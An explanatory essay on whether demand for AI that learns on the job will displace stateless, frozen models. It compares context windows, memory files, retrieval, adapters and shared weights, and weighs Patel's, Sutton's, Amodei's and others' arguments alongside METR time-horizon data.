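# Will demand for on-the-job learning end the use of stateless AI models?

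## Stateless models and where an AI system can keep what it learns

Most AI models in commercial use today learn nothing lasting from the work they do. A company trains a model, stops the training, and sells access to the result. The model's parameters then stay the same until the company replaces it with a new version. Engineers call such a model stateless because it carries nothing from one session to the next unless outside software supplies it again. Some argue that stateless models cannot last, because real jobs need workers who improve with experience and buyers will prefer AI that does the same. But a fixed model is easier to test and audit, and it cannot absorb one customer's information and repeat it to another. Software around the model may also be able to keep notes good enough that the model itself never has to change.

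### What happens in a single call

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is all the text it can take into account at one time, including its own reply. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the training data. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports a window of a million tokens for each of those two models.

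A program uses the model by sending it a request. The simplest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* sends "Hello, Claude" and gets back "Hello!", using 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. By default, the service doesn't keep the conversation between requests, so to continue, the program has to send the greeting, the reply and the new question together, which takes 30 input tokens. A programmer can even make up the earlier reply, and the model will continue from it. (An optional beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.) What seems to the user like one conversation is therefore a series of separate requests, each starting from the same weights and a slightly longer transcript.

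The models behind those calls are produced in a cycle that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers update their models by collecting feedback, then training, testing and releasing a new version. But no model learns while customers use it, so a government institute that tests one for dangerous capabilities is testing the same model that customers get. Each saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint, and companies often sell checkpoints under dated names. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name.

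### Five places to keep experience

An agent is a model running inside software, often called a harness, that lets it act in steps, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending an e-mail. Suppose a maker of commercial ovens uses an agent to process about 300 supplier invoices a week. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, then either books it for payment or passes it to a clerk. Doing this work well depends largely on local knowledge. The steel supplier includes freight in its unit prices, so its invoices never match the orders. The cleaning contractor restarts its invoice numbers every January, which sets off the check for duplicates. An experienced clerk also has a feel, hard to put into words, for which mismatches deserve a phone call.

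The current context is the least permanent place for an AI system to keep what it learns. When a clerk explains the freight to an agent, the agent allows for it for the rest of the session, with its weights unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning. The firm's software holds the text, so the firm can read it, copy it, or drop it by leaving it out of the next call. The company that hosts the model may also keep copies, even if the model itself is stateless. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models among others, describes them as stateless and says they store no prompts. However, its service keeps message history for customers who use certain features, and it may set aside samples of suspicious text for abuse review.

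A context window cannot hold a whole job, either. If each invoice adds 2,000 tokens, a million-token window is full after 500 invoices, less than two weeks' work. Each call also rereads everything before it, so handling *n* invoices with one call each means processing 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, or about 1.6 million for the first 40. Letta, a company that builds memory software for agents, points out that caching reduces this processing considerably, but it also reports that models reason worse as the window fills.

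Notes and files last longer. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model outputs a request to view, create, edit or delete a file in a memory folder, and the customer's software carries it out on storage the customer controls. The service also instructs the model to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context might be lost at any moment. The oven maker can read or delete any line, restore yesterday's version if today's edits did harm, or copy the folder to an agent that runs on another company's model. Consumer products give users less control. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can inspect a summary of remembered facts, but the summary omits some. To remove a fact, a user must delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any copies in files or connected apps, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

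Retrieved records are the firm's existing documents, such as contracts, old invoices and correspondence. Search software finds the ones that look relevant and pastes them into the model's context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Anthropic uses it to let Claude search a user's past chats. In Microsoft's version, the documents stay in whatever store the customer designates and the service doesn't create another, so the customer keeps control over reading, copying and deleting them. Records tend to outlast notes because the firm would keep them even without an agent.

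A customer's adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Nobody can read an adapter like a note, so finding out what it holds means attaching it and testing how the model behaves. Who may delete or copy it depends on who hosts it. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog* allows customers to delete a privately fine-tuned model at any time but not to download it. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with their base models, so a firm that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on how it handles invoices would lose that version on 14 January 2027. On 6 January, OpenAI stops accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, even from active customers. A firm that trains an adapter for a downloadable model on its own machines can copy and keep the adapter, though it works only with that model.

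The shared weights, which serve every customer, are the most permanent store and the hardest to correct. They are as unreadable as an adapter. Only the developer can copy them unless it publishes them, and then anyone can copy them and the copies can't be recalled. Deleting a single fact is unreliable. "Unlearning" methods slightly adjust the weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material, but *QUAIL* (2026) shows how that material can return when someone compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Compression rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values (sixteen at four bits), so a change smaller than half the gap between two values usually disappears. With standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value they would have had without unlearning, and in some settings over 80% of the forgotten knowledge came back.

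Developers mostly avoid the problem for business customers by keeping their data out of training. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' chats unless they opt in or send the material as feedback. OpenAI excludes business workspaces by default, but it may train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

For the invoice agent, the five stores would work out roughly like this:

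| Where experience is kept | Week one | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| Current context only | The written instructions, plus whatever a clerk has typed that session | The same; a clerk still explains the freight every morning |
| Notes and files | An empty folder, then one line about freight after the first correction | A short file on most suppliers, some of them out of date |
| Retrieved records | Three years of invoices and contracts, searchable from the first day | The same archive plus about 7,800 invoices with the clerks' corrections, useful when the search finds the right one |
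| The firm's adapter | Nothing about the firm, unless someone trains it on the archive beforehand | The freight adjustment, made without any reminder, and perhaps some of the clerk's feel for a suspicious mismatch |
| Shared weights | General bookkeeping | General bookkeeping, possibly from a newer release; nothing about this firm unless it has let the developer train on its data |

The freight rule fits in a sentence, so a note can store it as well as an adapter can, and an auditor can check the note. It is harder to decide where to keep the clerk's feel for a suspicious mismatch. If an adapter can learn it from months of corrections while no one can write it down usefully, that is a reason to change the weights, though a much weaker one if a good set of worked examples in the archive works just as well.

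### Whether the system remembers and whether the model changes

A bare AI model retains nothing between sessions, but many products built on one do, and the three described here do so without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, sorted by topic, that Claude adds to during a chat and the user can edit. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews many past conversations and revises what ChatGPT has stored, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once the trip is over. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, sessions of Claude Code, a programming agent, start with an empty context and then load the user's instructions and the agent's own notes.

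*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve over a series of professional assignments, puts the distinction in one line:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for everything the system keeps outside them, *e* for the latest experience, and *U* for the procedure that turns experience into a changed system. With a frozen model, only the outside store changes, and the result is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Training the shared model changes θ, and so does training an adapter if its numbers count as weights. The phrase "continual learning" covers both changing the weights and changing only the outside store. Research on networks that learn one task after another goes back to 1989, when experiments showed that new training could overwrite old knowledge (catastrophic forgetting), and for three decades the phrase meant changing weights.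 From 2023 researchers built agents that keep lessons as text, and the phrase was applied to them too. Readers therefore learn little from a claim about continual learning unless they know where the learning is stored.

A system can improve while the model's weights, θ, stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) keeps a library of skill folders containing instructions and code. When a task fails, a model call reviews the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible for the failure and rewrites it. An automatic test guards against rewrites that make performance worse. The system scored 13.7 percentage points higher than a static version of itself on GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants.

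A system that keeps its experience may not benefit from it. Letta, which has a commercial reason to be optimistic about written memory, concedes that models use context very well but do not reliably write notes that help with later tasks. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, every system ran on frozen weights and carried its notes forward, and the best cleared 47.7% of the levels. That figure reflects how hard the assignments were as well as any failure to learn from them.

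### Four ways it could turn out

The outcome closest to present practice is the frozen model with memory, in which the weights stay fixed and the system keeps its experience as text. The invoice agent has its folder and archive, so the firm can switch to next year's model without starting again.

With separate learners, each customer has its own weights or adapter, which learn only from that customer. The start-up Engram is pursuing a similar approach. Its founders propose in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights, so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years does.

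A shared model with checked updates is one model that everyone uses, retrained at short intervals on data from that use and tested before each release. It is retrained more often than today's models, and more of its training data comes from customers' work.

When a shared model learns while in use, its updates reach users without being tested first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. By month six, CodeBot is no longer the model that evaluators examined.

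Only live learning in a shared model would show that demand had overcome the pressures toward statelessness, because buyers would have wanted learning enough to give up both the fixed model that testers rely on and the separation between customers' data. If the frozen model with memory prevails, those pressures will have held, and buyers will have got improving systems another way. Separate learners and checked updates are compromises. With separate learners, the weights change, but the oven maker's freight terms stay hidden from its rivals. Checked updates always keep a tested, frozen checkpoint in service, though they mix many customers' experience in one set of weights.

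The boundaries can blur. A shared model retrained every hour, with only a few minutes of automatic tests, would effectively be learning live. An adapter that updates itself overnight without any test recreates the evaluators' problem separately for each customer.

The outcomes also differ over what "the AI" refers to. A shared model that learns, whether live or release by release, is a single learner with a history. Copies that learn separately would be many learners, which start out alike and become less so each month. With a frozen model and a folder of notes, it is hard to identify a lasting learner, since the model gains no history after training and the notes can later move to another company's model. Letta observes that two copies of one model with different contexts can behave as entirely different agents, and it expects the notes to outlast any model that uses them.

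## The case that jobs require learning from experience

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is the best-known advocate of the view that a folder of notes can't carry everything an AI worker needs. If it could, there would be little reason to update the model's weights. He argues that people are worth employing mainly because of the context and corrections they absorb over months. Prompts and instructions don't convey these, so a model with fixed weights can do many tasks but can't take over a job. An AI that could take over a job would be worth far more to buyers, and the company selling it should win the market. Patel has held all but the last of these claims since 2025. He has argued both for and against the claim that the company would win the market.

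### A hundred hours of podcast work

In a June essay, Patel (2025) said he had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast that used language models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and draft essays with him one passage at a time. These are short, self-contained text tasks, which ought to suit a language model, but he scored the results 5 out of 10. He thought the bigger problem was that the models didn't get better with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. With a model, he could keep adjusting the prompt, which achieved little, or use reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. That would have meant building a separate practice environment for each small part of an editor's work. Claude 4 Opus could technically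 rewrite his transcripts, but he kept paying a person to do it.

One of Patel's examples slightly weakens his case. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and pasted it in, the next suggestions were good. The model could learn his taste in context from very few examples, but it lost all of this when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably help. Claude Code would often reverse an optimisation he had worked out with it because the summary had left out the reason for the change. Much of his complaint is therefore that models don't keep what they learn.

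He answers people who propose better notes with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A pupil tries the instrument once, makes a mistake and leaves the room. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries. However good the notes become, no pupil will play well at the first attempt. The comparison is vivid but loaded, because playing an instrument is a bodily skill, harder to put into words than most office work, and the pupils are beginners, whereas a model can already write, code and keep books. The invoice agent is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and gets the last player's notes, which would help her a good deal.

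The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted even the saxophone case. He argued that the notes can run to millions of tokens, the pupil can build tools, and the teacher can send in the same pupil in the same state of mind as often as he likes. He suggested opening each essay session with a curated set of similar exercises, and preserving the lost optimisation by explaining it in a code comment, though he didn't know whether the comment would work yet. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would handle the podcast tasks, but that nobody had made this an easy-to-use feature. Neither reported trying these fixes on Patel's tasks, and Patel's own evidence is one user's experience with models that are now eighteen months old, so the exchange didn't settle whether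 text can convey what a worker learns from experience.

### Tasks, jobs and what the labs pay for

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to AI companies' spending on practice environments, which firms build to teach models particular skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since they could pick up Excel at work the way people do. If models won't soon learn on the job, in his view, AI with the full range of human abilities isn't close.

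Patel considered the reply that teaching a model a skill once is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it again, and he accepted it for common tools such as browsers. That concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. A company that expected on-the-job learning within two years would still train skills in advance, both to have something to sell in the meantime and to make the model competent enough for customers to let it start work. Patel wrote in 2026 that this training is what makes an agent good enough to go out and get experience. The labs' spending on it is decent evidence that they had no efficient on-the-job learner in 2025, but weak evidence about how long they would need to get one.

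The same essay makes a better argument, that people are useful because they can learn a task without a training pipeline built for it. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel thought the training would have to fit the way that particular lab prepares its slides, and the next lab's small task would need another pipeline. Colleagues can simply tell a human assistant what to look for, and she generalises. By Patel's count, a job involves a hundred things a day that need judgment and local knowledge, and they differ from one day to the next.

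Employers may not need an AI that learns on the job. Patel guessed in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because firms couldn't use such models as actual employees. But Mowshowitz expected people to build work around what the models could do. The oven maker, for instance, might need fewer clerks without automating any one clerk's whole job. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, thinks scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

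Greenblatt agreed with Patel that mass automation would take further progress. But he thought models were failing at most useful tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job, such as being poor agents or getting confused. Models have improved a great deal since then, so Patel's premise is easier to test. If a capable model still can't do a job, a failure to learn is a likelier explanation than it was in 2025.

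### The big world hypothesis

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, supports Patel's view. He told Patel in November 2025 that people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning instead. He compared the superintelligence he imagines releasing to an eager 15-year-old, a great student who knows little so far and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. He also said that nobody yet knows how to build such a system.

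Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has made similar arguments for decades. In 2025 he wrote the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that AlphaZero's success made him feel vindicated, but that games are a special case because their rules are known in advance. He said AI still can't learn a model of an unfamiliar world and then plan with it. He and Javed, another former student, have founded a start-up, Oak Lab, to work on this problem.

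Their explanation of why learning can't stop is the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes its claim that in many decision problems, the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Sutton reasons that because the world contains many other agents, no single agent can have more than a severely approximate model of it. The agent does best to fit that model to the part of the world it is in now, and refit it when it moves on. On this view, more computing power doesn't let the agent catch up, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. For example, the oven maker's agent may improve, but so will the software its suppliers use to write invoices.

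Developers cannot prepare for everything beforehand either. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. An expert would have to work out what training data the drone needed before anyone could generate it artificially. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also sets out a rival possibility, in which learned simulators converge on the process that generates reality. An agent trained in such a simulator could cope with the real world without further learning.

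*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) asked for test environments in which the best agent of limited capacity would never stop learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, constructed a mathematical setting with that property. Their agent is a program running inside a larger computation, so its environment always exceeds it. Writing *x* for what the agent observes, *y* for what it does and *m* for its internal state, each step is

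$$y = \pi(x, m), \qquad m' = u(x, m)$$

where π chooses the action and *u* updates the state. In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

"Suboptimal" here refers only to a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's behaviour keeps growing more complex while staying predictable from its past. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measured it as how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with an agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that has stopped can't do well on it. The proof doesn't address whether processing invoices resembles the setting it describes, which is an empirical question.

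Lewandowski and colleagues suggest thinking of the internal state *m* as a network's parameters, but their definition would also fit a frozen model's folder of notes, if the folder counts as part of the agent. So the hypothesis supports the case for a system that never stops learning, but leaves open whether that learning has to change the weights.

### Why the weights?

Sutton and Javed have a separate reason for wanting the weights to change. Javed grants that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but he thinks some changes go deeper. People who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, can't walk at first, and over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Their brains replace a method that had worked for twenty years. A note couldn't supply that kind of learning, though an accounts clerk seldom has to relearn anything so basic.

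Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) considers the opposing case that a long enough context window could make changing the weights unnecessary. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, but if those six months fitted into a context window, the weights might never need to change. Patel's reply is partly about how much memory this would take. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, learned from 15 trillion tokens, so training stored about 0.075 bits per token. When the same model reads a token in context, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. Patel also thinks compression helps learning, since people learn by reducing experience to intuitions, and those with near-perfect recall of meaningless detail can struggle with abstraction.

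These figures are an argument against keeping an ever-growing transcript, but not against notes, which are also compressed. A 20-token note about the steel supplier's freight would take 6.4 megabytes of working data at Llama's rate, however many invoices it took to learn. Patel's case against notes rests on the saxophone example and his belief that nobody can build up new skills by passing notes to themselves. *When Memories Get Good* predicts instead that models' use of written memory will keep improving and become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

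Patel acknowledges that changing a model's weights takes far more examples than the handful it can learn from in context. The code editor Cursor has a suggestion model that does learn from use, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day just to predict which edits users will accept. A single accounts department produces far less data than that. As a customer, Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. He says that simply updating a model on one person's examples also leads to catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers curable with the right algorithm.

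To get round the shortage of data, Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation. One copy of the model acts as the teacher, with a whole session in its context, while another copy attempts the task without that context. Training compares the probabilities the two assign to each token and moves the second copy towards the first. Nobody has to score the finished work, and every token gives some guidance. But the method works only if the model has already learned the right lesson in context. The weights then serve as a place to store that lesson, and they need to do so better than a well-kept file, which researchers can test directly.

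Patel has given different dates depending on how good the learning has to be. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months as his video editor, it would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human would. He expected a "broken early version" long before that, because labs release innovations quickly. In December he predicted that a lab would release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years. In a June 2026 essay he described how, at the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs-up, and have the week's lessons distilled into the base model. Others expect faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning by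 the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the problem is easier than it looks.

### One learner for every job

Patel is "explosively bullish" in the long run because AI models could merge what they learn, which people can't do. Copies of a model could work as accountants, editors and lab assistants at the same time and then combine their lessons, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further improvement in its algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him that specialised agents could go out to work while a central model periodically absorbed what they learned. When Patel put the idea of pooled learning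 to Sutskever, Sutskever agreed that rapid economic growth was possible but found its speed hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. Greenblatt added that the move to superintelligence might be slower if learning takes a lot of computing.

If pooling works, a shared model has a large advantage over separate learners. The oven maker's own adapter would learn only from the firm's invoices, while a shared model would learn from those of every firm that uses it. But the more Patel is right about what makes workers valuable, the smaller this advantage becomes. He says that the knowledge a job requires is particular to the company, and that it "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". Knowing that the steel supplier includes freight is useless to a firm that buys from someone else. General skills, such as recognising a suspicious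 mismatch, do transfer, but Patel expects diminishing returns from pooling them. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. The size of the shared model's advantage therefore depends on how much of a job's learning is general, which could be measured.

### Would competition deliver it?

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel described how learning from use could change the AI market. The company with the best model would attract more and harder work, which would improve its model further. Holding a model back would mean losing experience. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June, a delay that would have meant four months of lost experience if the model had been learning from use. AI companies could also charge more,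 because a customer who changed supplier would have to give up a model with months of knowledge of the firm and train a new one.

This is in tension with what he had written eight months earlier. In December he expected no runaway winner, because rivals would see how the first version worked and soon copy it, and because earlier supposed advantages, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition. The two views are partly compatible, since every AI company could have captive customers even if none had a better method. But he leans in opposite directions in the two essays on the empirical question of whether use improves a model faster than rivals can copy it.

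Demand alone doesn't determine which design wins. The oven maker wants an agent that stops asking about freight, and it cares whether the fix is in the weights or in a file only because it can take the file to another supplier. Patel expects businesses to resist being locked in. He expects AI companies to respond by offering discounts to customers who let a model train on their work, and perhaps by refusing their best models to those who won't. If he is right, part of the pressure to change weights will come from sellers who profit from the lock-in. Sellers also have to be able to build models that learn this way, and Javed describes what is missing as "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Sutskever expects a strong force to deploy AI that learns quickly, but he allows that regulation might stop it.

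Cost would favour large customers over small ones. Hardware runs a model efficiently only when it serves many requests with the same weights at once, and Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large model, needs more than 2,400 at a time. A big company with its own version of the weights might generate that much traffic. A single user with a private version could need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work. An adapter avoids much of this extra computing because customers still share the large model underneath. If adapters can hold what a firm's agent learns, small firms could afford learning too. If they can't, a firm the size of the oven maker may be offered only a frozen model and a folder of notes, even if demand for AI that learns is strong.

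## The case that frozen models with written memory are enough

The oven maker may not lose much if all it can get is a frozen model and a folder of notes. Dario Amodei, whose company sells frozen models, thinks broad training and long contexts could be enough to automate most work. Others also count on well-kept notes to carry lessons from one session to the next, and on frequent new releases to raise the model's general ability. They mostly accept Patel's description of how workers improve, but think a model can get similar results with fixed weights.

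### Reading the codebase

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei when a model would match a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes and his audience's. Amodei expected that once a model could operate a computer reliably, it would do the job by studying past interviews, the edit history and the public's reactions, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. Patel now gave models perhaps 7 out of 10 for picking clips, up from the 5 he had given them for such tasks in June 2025. But he still couldn't help a model get better at the job the way he could help an employee.

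Amodei then turned to programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code, and he seldom heard anyone complain that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel thought programming was a special case, because a codebase is an "external scaffold of memory" and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that if reading the code is enough, a model can do in its context what takes a new engineer six months.

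The need for new weights then depends on how much of a job's knowledge is recorded, which employers can partly control. But a model that reads those records may still not match someone who has worked from them for years. Patel mentioned a 2025 study in which experienced developers who used AI on software they already knew felt more productive but got about 20% less done. The study is a problem for Amodei's argument because these developers had already learned on the job, though it tested older models. Amodei, whose company sells the models he was assessing, answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous and estimated them at 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

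Amodei called in-context learning a little weaker and more short-term than human learning. He was confident that it and broad training would bring in trillions of dollars, but he wasn't sure they would be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and said Anthropic was working on it. So he expects models that learn on the job to arrive, but after current methods can already earn most of the money, which would give buyers less reason to insist on them.

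Nathan Lambert rejects Patel's standard altogether. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares AI developers to aircraft builders who have given up on building a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers to the Boeing 737. He expects language model systems to learn continually, though not in the way people do, and he doesn't think AI has to replace workers one for one to be valuable. His evidence that scaling will produce such learning is thin, consisting mostly of how quickly models pick up context and how much ChatGPT's memory had improved for him.

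### How much of a job fits in a context window

Suppose an agent reads 30,000 tokens a day, or about 22,000 English words. A 15-million-token window would hold 500 days of text, far more than the six months that employers often allow a new recruit, while a million-token window would hold 33 days. The invoice agent, which handles 300 invoices a week, would fill the 15-million-token window in 25 weeks. Jobs that involve video or long phone calls would use even more of the window.

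Windows would have to grow fifteenfold to reach that size. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts their growth at 30 times a year, which would reach that size in about ten months. Patel was more sceptical, recalling that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023, then stayed at roughly that size for two years. Growth from 2020 to 2023 was about fourfold a year, and at that rate a fifteenfold increase would take two years.

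Amodei sees this as an engineering problem because companies only have to train models on longer contexts and find the memory to serve them. At the rate given earlier for Llama 3 70B, one user's 15-million-token context would need 4.8 terabytes of working data, about a third of the fast memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Some newer models store less data per token, but keeping a full transcript of a job still takes a lot of memory.

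### Notes that outlive the model

Notes need much less room. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the essay subtitled *When Memories Get Good*, proposes that a model write two things after each task. Short notes stay in the context window from then on, while detailed documentation goes on disk, where later sessions can look it up. In the essay's example, the model has a million-token window and reserves half of it for the task in hand. It does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, so the remaining space lasts

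$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days.}$$

By then the developer has released a better model, which takes over the notes and compresses them. The essay suggests that this, together with a longer context window, might add another 50 days. Halving the notes would add only 25 days, so the window would have to grow by 250,000 tokens to add the other 25.

Whether the scheme can continue indefinitely depends on how fast the notes build up. If a model adds *n* tokens of notes a day, and a new release every *R* days cuts the notes to a fraction *c* of their length, their length just before each release levels off at

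$$\frac{nR}{1-c}.$$

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 75 days after Opus 4.5. If releases stayed that far apart and each one halved the notes, adding 10,000 tokens a day would cause the notes to level off at 1.5 million tokens, three times the space available. At 1,000 a day they would level off at 150,000, which fits easily. The essay treats the higher rate as close to a worst case, because most notes can just point to a document on disk. The size of the context window therefore matters less than whether the model can pick out the few facts it always needs in context.

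According to the essay, models have been bad at this because it is hard to know which of their knowledge comes from the current session and to guess how a fresh copy will interpret a note. The essay proposes training models to do it by scoring each set of notes on how well a fresh copy performs with them, minus a penalty for length. About 89% of the follow-up tasks would come from the same kind of work, 1% would repeat the original task, and 10% would come from unrelated work so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. The essay's author had not tried this.

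### New releases as a substitute for experience

Employees gain both general skill and local knowledge on the job, and new model releases can supply the general skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Amodei named unreliable computer use as one of the obstacles in February, and customers got this improvement without teaching the model anything.

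General models may also be improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The faster general models improve, the less a customer gains by training its own version of an old one.

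Training won't teach a new release that the steel supplier includes freight in its prices unless somebody has published the fact. One commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends putting documentation online and expects later models to train on it. That suits a writer with a public website, but the oven maker wants to keep its suppliers' terms private, so it would still need the notes.

### What METR's time horizons measure

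In 2025, Greenblatt told Patel that other weaknesses were holding models back more than their inability to learn. His example was software engineering, where models couldn't yet match people who had three hours for a task. Models have since gone well past three hours on METR's tests. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

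All of this happened without learning on the job, so Greenblatt seems to have been right about software. But he only partly supports the case for frozen models, because the simple fine-tuning he recommended for Patel's podcast tasks would change the weights. He also thought that reinforcement learning could come to resemble how people learn at work, which is by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but he saw both as differences of degree.

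The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single figure. Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however he treated the human completion times. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

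A bigger limitation for the argument about learning is that the measure treats each task separately, so it can't show whether an agent does its hundredth task for an employer better than its first. The length of a task also doesn't indicate how much a worker has to remember. Writing a decoder for an unfamiliar file format and fixing a bug in a large program might each take an hour. But everything needed for the decoder might be in a few example files, while the bug would take an hour only for an engineer who has known the program for years.

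The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when the scoring considers the work as a whole. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

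Models appear less capable in real workplaces. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that those he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because he estimated the METR figures from a different index of model ability. Some of the tasks that employees set may also have been impossible. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Patel could blame the models' lack of experience at Epoch, while Greenblatt could blame weaknesses that the next release might fix. Giving the same agents the same job for several months and letting them keep their notes would help distinguish these explanations.

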